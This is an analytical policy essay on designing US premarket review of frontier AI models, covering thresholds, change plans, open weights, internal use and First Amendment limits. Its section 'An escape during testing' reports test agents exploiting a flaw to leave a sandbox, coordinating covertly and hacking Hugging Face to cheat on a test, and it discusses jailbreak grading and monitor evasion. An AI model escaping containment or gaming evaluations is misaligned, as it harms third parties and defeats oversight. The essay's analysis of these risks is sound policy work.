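Wide discretion can also favour the companies under review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers may prefer informal bargaining with the White House to a law that binds everyone, if they are confident of their access. Trump's order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. It set no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early, and no date by which everyone else must have it. A law firm quickly advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection.

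The June order gave critics reason to worry about retaliation, which makes review too harsh. The same lack of rules also allows capture, which makes review too lenient. A company with good connections can persuade officials to lift a restriction, while one without them may not learn which arguments would work. The Brennan Center describes how David Sacks, after leaving the White House, helped delay the order until its review period fell from 90 days to 30. The shorter period may well have been the better policy, but other companies and the public had no equivalent opportunity to comment.

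Weak agencies make capture more likely. The Brennan Center reports that the federal cybersecurity agency, one of the three designing the tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Reviewers who can't test a model themselves have to rely on what its developer, or a competitor, tells them. Amazon's warning may have been sincere, and a regulator should welcome reports from competitors, who know what to look for. But it should repeat their tests itself before acting, or soon afterwards if the danger is urgent.

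### Delays that nobody can plan for

Customers suffer from unpredictability too. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every product and internal tool that could send requests to Fable, and to be ready to block or reroute those requests. A hospital or bank that had built software on the model would have had no warning, and on June 12 it would not have known when the model would return. If there had been a published maximum of, say, 21 days for a first decision, it could have kept a substitute ready for that long.

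The Brennan Center asks what happens if the voluntary 30-day review period ends while the government is still testing, or while it and the developer disagree about a repair. The developer may formally go ahead, but developers have learned from the June order to ask first, and no published deadline limits how long the government can take to answer. A slow reviewer can therefore hold back a release as an approval agency could, but has no duty to reach a decision.

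### Competing remedies

Critics from left and right want Congress to replace the informal system with a law, but they disagree about who should hold the power. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. The override would be weaker than it sounds because, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can generally overturn an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. An automatic expiry date, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be a better check.

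The Cato Institute wants a narrower law, with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. It considers the current process worse than the FDA's in some ways, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Such an authority could hire specialists and build experience, but it would stay independent only if the president could not dismiss its leaders at will. The Supreme Court has weakened such protection since 2020.

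Ball would move much of the judgement out of government. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, should certify developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Officials would have fewer opportunities to favour or punish a particular company. The weakness is that a developer that expects to fail can stay out.

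Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a stricter proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and companies would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators that compete to achieve them. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier.

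Competition among private verifiers could produce better tests and pay for scarce experts. It could also reward leniency, as it did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities. A regulator could reduce that risk by assigning verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose. The auditors in the September accord don't even hold a government licence that could be revoked. The government would still need its own emergency power, whoever checks the models day to day, because a private body can't order a company to switch off a model.

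Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for grading jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) lists four factors: how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily people could discover the jailbreak. With such a scale, the June dispute would have been about where Fable's jailbreak fell on it. Officials could have argued that the jailbreak was easy to discover, and Anthropic that it unlocked almost nothing new. But a scale written by the companies it applies to could be too lenient, so a regulator should adopt one only after outsiders have commented on it, and should keep the right to revise it.

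The government's discretion over which customers get access to a model needs the tightest limits. General criteria can capture any scientific judgement involved, and approving customers one by one gives officials a favour to hand out each time. The EPA restricts the more dangerous pesticides to certified applicators, but anyone who meets the published requirements can be certified. Early access to a powerful model could work the same way. Any company that runs critical infrastructure, secures its systems to a stated standard and accepts monitoring would qualify, and officials would have to give written reasons for turning one away.

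## What would be approved when models change, spread and run before release?

When the FDA approved Medtronic's balloon catheter, it approved one design for sale from a known date, and hospitals could have sent back a faulty batch. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model every few weeks, outsiders who obtain its weights can copy it, and the developer's own staff may use it for months before release. The law would also have to specify which models need approval.

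### Which models need approval

The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. But Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

The figure reportedly includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. A threshold of 10²⁶ may therefore still cover the company's most capable models, but it already misses others that are nearly as capable, and it will probably miss more over time. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year,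 a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after.

A lower threshold covers more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November Sacks objected that the proposed threshold could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. He said 10²⁵ FLOPs was about a hundredth of the computation used for the leading models. How serious this objection is depends on what happens to a company that crosses the threshold. A few days of standard tests would be a small expense compared with the training run, but a full approval review might not be.

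Another option is to measure the model itself during training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories set common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures, which suggest that pretraining loss is not a reliable guide to capability (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different text, but this does not affect the comparison among the Claude models. The difference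 came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan also warns that limiting only the first stage could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may make models harder to control.

| Threshold | When does the regulator know? | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | The developer can't avoid it by hiding test results | Dangerous models trained efficiently |
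| Capability | After someone tests the model | It measures the danger itself | Dangers nobody tested for, and everything before the test |
| Company size | From yearly accounts | Better training methods don't weaken it | Small developers, including those that modify another company's published model |

The choice of companies is also an open question in California. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on developers to manage their own risks and on the state to verify what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

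The best fix is to use an easy-to-measure threshold to decide which models get tested and a capability threshold to decide which need approval. The regulator could require any developer that spends more than $1 billion on AI, or trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, to run a standard set of tests on each new model. Only models that did well on the dangerous tasks would go to full review. If 200 models a year had to be tested and one in 20 did well enough on those tasks to need review, the regulator would have ten reviews to do.

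The drawback is that many harmless models would have to be tested, and some dangerous ones would still escape review because a small company had found a cheaper way to train them. *Certified Safe* warns that better training methods might also bring so many companies over a fixed threshold that the regulator couldn't handle the applications. A preliminary test would help with that too, provided the regulator could update it as quickly as the models improved.

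### Changes after approval

Medical devices change too, and the FDA has rules for most of these changes. The maker of an approved device must file a "PMA supplement" before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, and usually has to wait for approval. Two exceptions are useful for AI. A company can often adopt a new manufacturing method 30 days after telling the FDA, unless the agency objects. It can also make certain changes that improve safety, such as adding a warning to the label, before the FDA approves them.

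The maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The maker initially decides whether a change meets that standard, so the rule depends partly on the maker's honesty.

Neither procedure suits software that its maker expects to keep improving. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that reads retinal photographs could retrain it for a new camera, as long as the program still met the agreed accuracy.

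Such a plan works best when the company controls the changes and can predict them. Makers of devices based on generative AI often can't do either. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that these products may depend on models that change rapidly and often and that are not themselves medical devices. If a hospital chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose model, an update to that model can change the chatbot's advice.

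### Examining software like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by a consultancy, stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and proposes no policy change. The Congressional Research Service had found that no authorised device appeared to use generative AI, but Innolitics identifies one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it.

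The FDA's starting point is that nobody can test every input such a device might receive. Medical schools have the same problem, since no student can practise on every patient she will ever meet, and they solve it by examining her on a range of skills and then supervising her work. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes how this might work for software:

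1. The device takes the equivalent of a board exam. It has to recognise emergencies, stay within its role when a user tries to trick it, and give consistent answers when someone rephrases the question. Refusing too much also counts as a failure, as does sending every patient to the emergency department.
2. The maker then confirms the results under more realistic conditions. It might run the device on old patient records, let it work alongside doctors who can't see its answers, or have actors play patients. Only some devices would need a full clinical study.
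3. After the device goes on sale, the maker repeats the exam periodically, and independent clinicians check a sample of real conversations.

How much evidence the maker needs would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. For many devices, the standard might be a typical clinician's performance on the same task.

Most of this would transfer well. A regulator could test a general-purpose model for a range of dangerous skills, then watch how people use it, without having to list every use in advance. The standard of comparison would transfer less well. A device that makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary doctor is probably worth having, but a regulator couldn't judge a model's help with making pathogens against a human standard, because no amount of such help to strangers is acceptable from a human either.

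The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with this kind of application, strongly favours the change. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. It also says openly that the change would let companies start earning sooner. The argument is still a good one for errors that show up gradually and harm a few patients at a time, but not for dangers where the first failure might kill thousands, because monitoring would detect that failure too late to prevent the deaths. The EPA's record with conditional registration also shows that an agency can lose track of the data it was promised.

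### A change plan for AI models

The FDA would test the final product as patients and doctors use it, rather than the general-purpose model underneath. A regulator concerned with catastrophic misuse would also have to test the underlying model, since customers can build thousands of products on it that no official will see. They can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to tools such as a web browser or a laboratory robot. A model might only be able to describe a cyberattack when the regulator tests it, but be able to carry one out once a customer gives it access to a computer.

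The best fix is a change plan that sets the level of review by what a change could do. A developer should be able to tighten a safeguard immediately and tell the regulator afterwards, just as a device maker can add a warning. It could release routine updates under the plan if each new version passed the agreed tests. It would compare every score with that of the version the regulator approved, so that small increases couldn't build up. A new kind of tool, a large amount of further training or a loosened safeguard would need a new decision from the regulator. Customers who fine-tune a model on the developer's servers could work under the same plan, because the developer can test their versions too.

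The FDA's discussion paper also describes an idea that could help small companies that build on someone else's model. The model's developer could file confidential information once, covering the model's training, known failures and planned updates, and device makers could refer to that file with the developer's permission. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to take part. An AI law could make the file a condition of approval.

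A change plan takes less work than a new review for every update, but it lets developers retry until they pass. If a dangerous version has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test, and the developer may submit ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The plan should therefore require developers to report failed attempts, and a run of failures should trigger a new review. This would delay some harmless updates, including fixes for bugs that customers have complained about.

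### Copies that nobody can recall

*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator needs the power to recall a model because new behaviour can appear after release. It compares this with the US aviation regulator's grounding of Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024. It adds that any regulator with this power is in effect an approval regulator, since a company is unlikely to launch a product that officials are about to withdraw.

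That is true of models on the developer's own servers. An airline knows where its aircraft are, and a developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. Once weights are published, people can keep their own copies, so a recall order would mostly stop those who obey the law.

The two kinds of release therefore deserve different standards, even for the same model. In the earlier example, with a benefit of $10 billion and a potential harm of $1 trillion, the limit on the probability of disaster was about 1%. If the developer could withdraw the model in time to prevent 90% of the harm, the limit would rise to about 9%. A regulator that put the probability at 5% should let the developer host the model but not publish it.

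Open weights also have advantages that partly offset this. Researchers can study the model closely, a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can suddenly take it away from customers. But if these advantages doubled the benefit in the example, the limit for publication would rise only from 1% to about 2%. Publication also raises the probability of disaster, because the safeguards can be removed.

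Hosted models can't be fully recalled either. Users keep the answers they already have, and a competitor can use the model's answers to train a similar one. Withdrawing a model also harms businesses that depend on it. The EPA can reduce that kind of harm by letting farmers use up a cancelled pesticide, but a regulator couldn't sensibly let customers keep using a model it had withdrawn for helping to plan attacks.

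The most promising fix is to make publication of the weights a separate decision, after a period of hosted use. If users and testers had a 20% chance each month of discovering a hidden danger in a model, they would have about a 74% chance of finding it within six months, while the developer could still switch the model off. Before publication, testers should also try to remove the safeguards and train the model for dangerous tasks, with a budget that a serious attacker could afford.

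This rule would delay open models by six months, which matters most to the universities and small companies that rely on them. Some open-model developers can't afford to host a large model for the public and would need a partner with the servers. The rule would also help companies that sell only hosted access, so they will probably support it more strongly than the evidence justifies. The regulator could reduce these problems by exempting any model that adds little to what people can already download, as long as it compared every model with the same reference.

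### An escape during testing

In July 2026, an OpenAI model helped to break into another company before OpenAI had decided whether to release it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models, working as agents, found a previously unknown flaw in a software tool on OpenAI's network, got online and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The research model was responsible for much of the activity.

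The agents were trying to cheat on their test. About 1,200 of them traded messages on an unauthorised board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, so the company could have investigated weeks earlier. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later examined the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days.

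A veto over public release could not have stopped this, because OpenAI had not asked to release the research model. It might even make such accidents more common, since a regulator would have to ask for tests like these to learn how well a model can hack, and the most informative tests leave the safeguards off. The FDA and the EPA regulate experiments as well as sales for a similar reason.

California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident either. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, but the state concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A federal law might have the same gap. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion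 in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). Officials could argue that a model able to escape its test environment threatens something much worse than the intrusion it caused, but they would have to prove it. It would be simpler to require developers to report every escape, however little damage it did.

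### Theft and internal use

Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that the thief alone has the weights at first. In the example above, a hosted model that its developer could withdraw might do $100 billion of harm, against $1 trillion for one that nobody could recall. A 10% chance of theft would raise the expected harm from a dangerous hosted model to

90% × $100 billion + 10% × $1 trillion = $190 billion,

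and lower the acceptable probability of disaster from about 9% to 5%. Good security is therefore worth almost as much to a regulator as a much better test result. The model is worth stealing as soon as training has gone far enough, so checking security on the day of release is too late. *Certified Safe* would make the regulator's permission to train depend on it, but accepts that even heavy spending might not keep out a determined state.

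Internal use is harder to police because it has no obvious starting date. Engineers may start using a half-finished model to write code for its successor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that a faulty or compromised model used this way could introduce weaknesses into the company's software or corrupt the next model's training data. They would therefore define internal deployment by the task rather than by who has access, so that a public model counts if staff use it to build or test other models.

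One proposal is for developers to disclose what their internal models can do, which tasks they perform, how long they work without human direction and how the company checks them. A developer would repeat its standard tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because a public account of how a company uses its models could help competitors, and a description of its monitoring could help a misbehaving model avoid it.

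Reports depend on what the company notices, and OpenAI failed to follow up on the message board in May. Independent evaluators inside the company can look for problems themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). They would check safety practices, report incidents and track how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI.

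This is probably the best available fix for internal use, and it is less burdensome than requiring permission for every new experiment. But the evaluators would depend on the company for access. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company could redact whatever was not public. A law could give evaluators a right to enter and to take unredacted evidence to the regulator. The regulator would then hold several developers' most valuable secrets and need security as good as theirs.

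### Several gates instead of one

*Certified Safe* was an early attempt to deal with these difficulties together. It borrows from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft, in which the agency and the manufacturer agree on the requirements while the design is still taking shape. A developer planning a very large training run would go through these steps:

1. Before training, it tells the regulator about the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and shows that its security is good enough. The regulator then decides whether to authorise training.
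2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and writes a list of requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card", which states how the developer may release the model and what it must keep doing afterwards.

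This goes further than nuclear law, where construction permits and operating licences cover the plans and the finished product, because the regulator also follows the model throughout training. It also saves time, because the slow work of agreeing on the tests happens during training. Four separate 30-day reviews would delay a model by 120 days, and it might be out of date in 90.

The scheme is weakest on internal use. The release requirements apply only after training ends, by which time staff may have been using earlier versions for months. The scheme also asks officials to write a complete list of requirements for a model that nobody has seen. One answer, which *Certified Safe* itself recommends considering, is to estimate the model's capabilities at set points during training and compare them with the forecast. A mismatch would be a reason to stop and revise the list.

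Since then, lawmakers have mostly required developers to report on their models rather than get approval for them. AEI defends the state transparency laws as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Meanwhile, laboratories have begun to propose their own conditions for going further. Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Anthropic would instead base the limits on several measurements, including a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much of the work on new systems it does.

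These limits would apply during development, where a release veto has no effect, and would stop a developer that lacked adequate monitoring even if nothing had gone wrong yet. But each developer would judge its own monitoring, and the one that had just fallen behind would have the strongest reason to call it adequate. A regulator could make that decision instead, without supervising the rest of the company's work. It would have to publish the milestones in advance and be able to tell whether a developer had met them, which today would mean relying heavily on evidence from the developer's own staff.

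## Would a release veto survive in US courts?

The FDA may deprive patients of a treatment when it keeps a balloon catheter off the market, but it doesn't stop anyone from saying or hearing anything. Free-speech disputes over medical products mostly concern what companies say about them. In 2012, for example, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for uses the FDA had not approved.

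A language model produces text, and people use it to write, argue and learn, so a developer could challenge a release veto as a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication. US courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The developer could also argue that no statute authorized the veto.

### Is a model speech?

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get a government licence before posting the source code, the version that programmers write and read. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The panel also objected that the rules set no firm deadline for a licensing decision and gave applicants no proper review in court. The ruling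 isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before they could decide.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Later courts have relied on that qualification. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites rulings that upheld restrictions on software for breaking copy protection and for making untraceable guns.

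*Bernstein* and *Junger* involved code that people wrote for other people to read. A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that no person wrote or can read for ideas. Mark and Scher, who work for groups concerned about AI risk, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the programs used in training but not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. The Ninth Circuit panel left that question open, since Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was in source code. The comparison is still reasonable, because weights also instruct a machine.

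The opposing view is based on what the weights produce, since people speak through a model and others have a right to hear them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda, because the law burdened the readers. Developers might also claim rights of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer could argue that its choices about how a model answers are expression too.

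Mark and Scher accept part of this argument, since they expect that when people create text with a model, courts will protect it as the users' own speech. That makes their point about weights less decisive. Paper and ink aren't speech either, but in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on them because it burdened newspapers.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, weights or a model's answers are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. This is prudent, because a law that assumed weights were not speech could be struck down in the first case against it. Posting weights online is also the kind of release that most resembles publication and that a government most needs to stop in advance.

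### A ban or a licence

Courts are most hostile to orders that forbid a particular publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test associated with that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Few forecasts of AI risk could meet that test. In 1979 a district court did bar a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

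Licensing is a second kind of prior restraint, and courts sometimes allow it. Mark and Scher argue that requiring approval for AI releases would be a licensing system, which they call an "administrative" prior restraint. Because it would approve every model that met criteria set in advance, they expect courts to uphold it if it included the right procedural safeguards.

Much depends on whether judges see a safety test as a judgement on what a model says. A content-neutral rule need only be closely related to an important government interest. A rule that targets content must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and few rules meet that standard. Mark and Scher admit that a court could well apply the stricter standard to text-based safety tests.

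Whether a veto would survive may depend on the danger it addresses. A test like Zero Energy measures whether a model can break into a network, which looks like conduct. A veto based on that test would be easier to defend than one based on whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the pathogen test concerns the content of the model's answers.

A release veto might survive even the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. The case for restricting help with biological weapons is stronger. The government would have more trouble showing that the rule was narrow, because refusing a whole model over a few dangerous answers also blocks millions of harmless ones. A regulator should therefore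 have to consider safeguards or limited access before it refuses a release.

### The censor's burden of proof

Ronald Freedman, a cinema owner in Baltimore, showed a film in the early 1960s without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the licensing procedure was unconstitutional. It held that a censor must prove that the film is unprotected, either license it or go to court within a short fixed period, and leave the final decision to a judge who acts promptly.

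Those rules nearly reverse premarket approval.

| | Premarket approval of a device | A licence for speech under *Freedman* |
|---|---|---|
| Who must persuade? | The company | The government |
| What if officials do nothing? | The product stays off the market | They must license the speech or go to court by the deadline |
| Who goes to court after a refusal? | The company | The government |
| What does the judge decide? | Whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably | Whether the speech is unprotected |

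Mark and Scher list the government's burden of proof among the safeguards that a licence for speech needs, but they also describe an approval system in which companies must demonstrate safety. This leaves a gap in their argument, because under *Freedman* a law can't simply place the burden of proof on both the government and the companies.

A later case might spare the government from having to go to court and carry the burden of proof there. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion excused the city from both duties. It did so because Dallas was checking applicants' general qualifications rather than judging the content of speech, and because a business that needed a licence had a strong reason to sue. An AI developer would have at least as much reason, but the parties would still dispute whether a safety test judges content.

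The timetable would also be tight. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene photographs, and the trial court 60 days to decide. Testing a model takes longer than examining a photograph, so judges might allow a regulator 30 days. If the court then took 60, the developer would have waited 90 days and might have a better model ready, so a release law would need a faster court procedure.

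Merger review comes close to the *Freedman* model, because the government has to persuade a judge to block a deal. A merger-style law for AI releases would therefore be easier to defend than premarket approval.

For the few irreversible dangers where the developer should have to persuade the regulator, Congress could include a fallback in case a court found that the First Amendment applied. The regulator could then hold the release for a short fixed period, but would have to go to court and bear the burden of proof there. The government would lose some cases in which the evidence was unclear, including some where the model was dangerous.

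A licence for speech also needs clear standards. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit in Birmingham, Alabama, because the permit law left too much to officials' opinions. The federal government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models would fail this requirement if a court treated it as a licensing system. The government would answer that participation is voluntary. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

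### Do existing statutes allow a veto?

The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving foreign nationals access. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the requirement to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

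The main weakness is that giving customers access to Fable may not be an "export". Under the regulations, giving a foreigner controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release". A Fable customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

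Commerce's best reply is that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train a copy, as Anthropic itself has complained. But the same regulations exclude object code from this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay's conclusion that Commerce was stretching the rules seems right for access inside the country. Commerce would have a much stronger case if a developer gave the weights to a foreign company.

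Even a valid export control is poorly suited to vetoing releases. It can't forbid Americans to use a model, and the control on Fable ended all access only because Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone. The regulations also exempt software that its owner has already made widely available, which could help a developer that posts its weights for anyone to download.

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable, challenged the June order in a suit filed in Washington on June 23. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped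 the case, according to its lawyers' note, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit ended without settling whether the order was legal. Courts can sometimes rule on a short restriction after it ends if it is likely to recur, but only if a plaintiff keeps pursuing the case.

Other statutes are no better suited to a release veto. The emergency law behind most US sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritise defence orders and collect information from companies. Mark and Scher argue that it is a poor basis for keeping a product off the market because Congress wrote it to secure supplies.

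### Why Congress would have to act

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it push the country's electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI approval. The government could reply that national security is different, a position that Justice Brett Kavanaugh has supported. That might help defend a narrow order against one model, but it is a weak argument for a permanent system covering a whole industry.

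*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) makes vague laws even riskier. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose a law let a regulator block models that give "material assistance" to weapon makers. A judge would decide whether "material" covers advice that saves an expert a week. The judge would still defer considerably to the regulator's prediction that a particular model would save that week. Congress can also explicitly delegate a choice to an agency, so an AI law should state that the regulator may set and revise the capability thresholds.

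The regulator would still have to justify each refusal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court threw out the repeal of a car safety rule because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. A regulator that refused a model without considering the developer's proposed safeguards could lose for the same reason.

The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review of an agency's reasons. A company can still argue that an order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. The exemption helps explain why officials might prefer export controls, even where they are poorly suited to the problem.

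### How long a rule takes

A regulator normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones. For a major rule, executive orders and statutes typically provide for up to 90 days of White House review before the proposal, 60 days for comments, up to another 90 days of review and a 60-day wait before the rule takes effect. These periods can total 300 days, not counting time to draft the rule or answer comments. A developer that releases a model every three months could release three in that time.

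In practice, rules can take much longer. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 2019 to write new licensing rules for advanced reactors, and they took effect in April 2026.

The notice-and-comment requirement has exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs, and Mark and Scher think AI rules might qualify. But a regulator that relied on these exceptions for every new test would risk lawsuits, and a court could strike down both the test and any refusal based on it. A safer statute would require full notice and comment once, for the main standard, then let the regulator add tests after a short comment period, or immediately in an emergency if it took comments afterwards.

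### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Two courts disagreed in 2026 about the government's power over an AI company, although neither case concerned a release. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each one in a different court.

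On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, which the government linked in the memorandum to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

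Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Once Anthropic had shown that this criticism was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without it. The government failed to prove this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted similar restrictions for two years while praising the product. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded the statute, acted arbitrarily and denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand.

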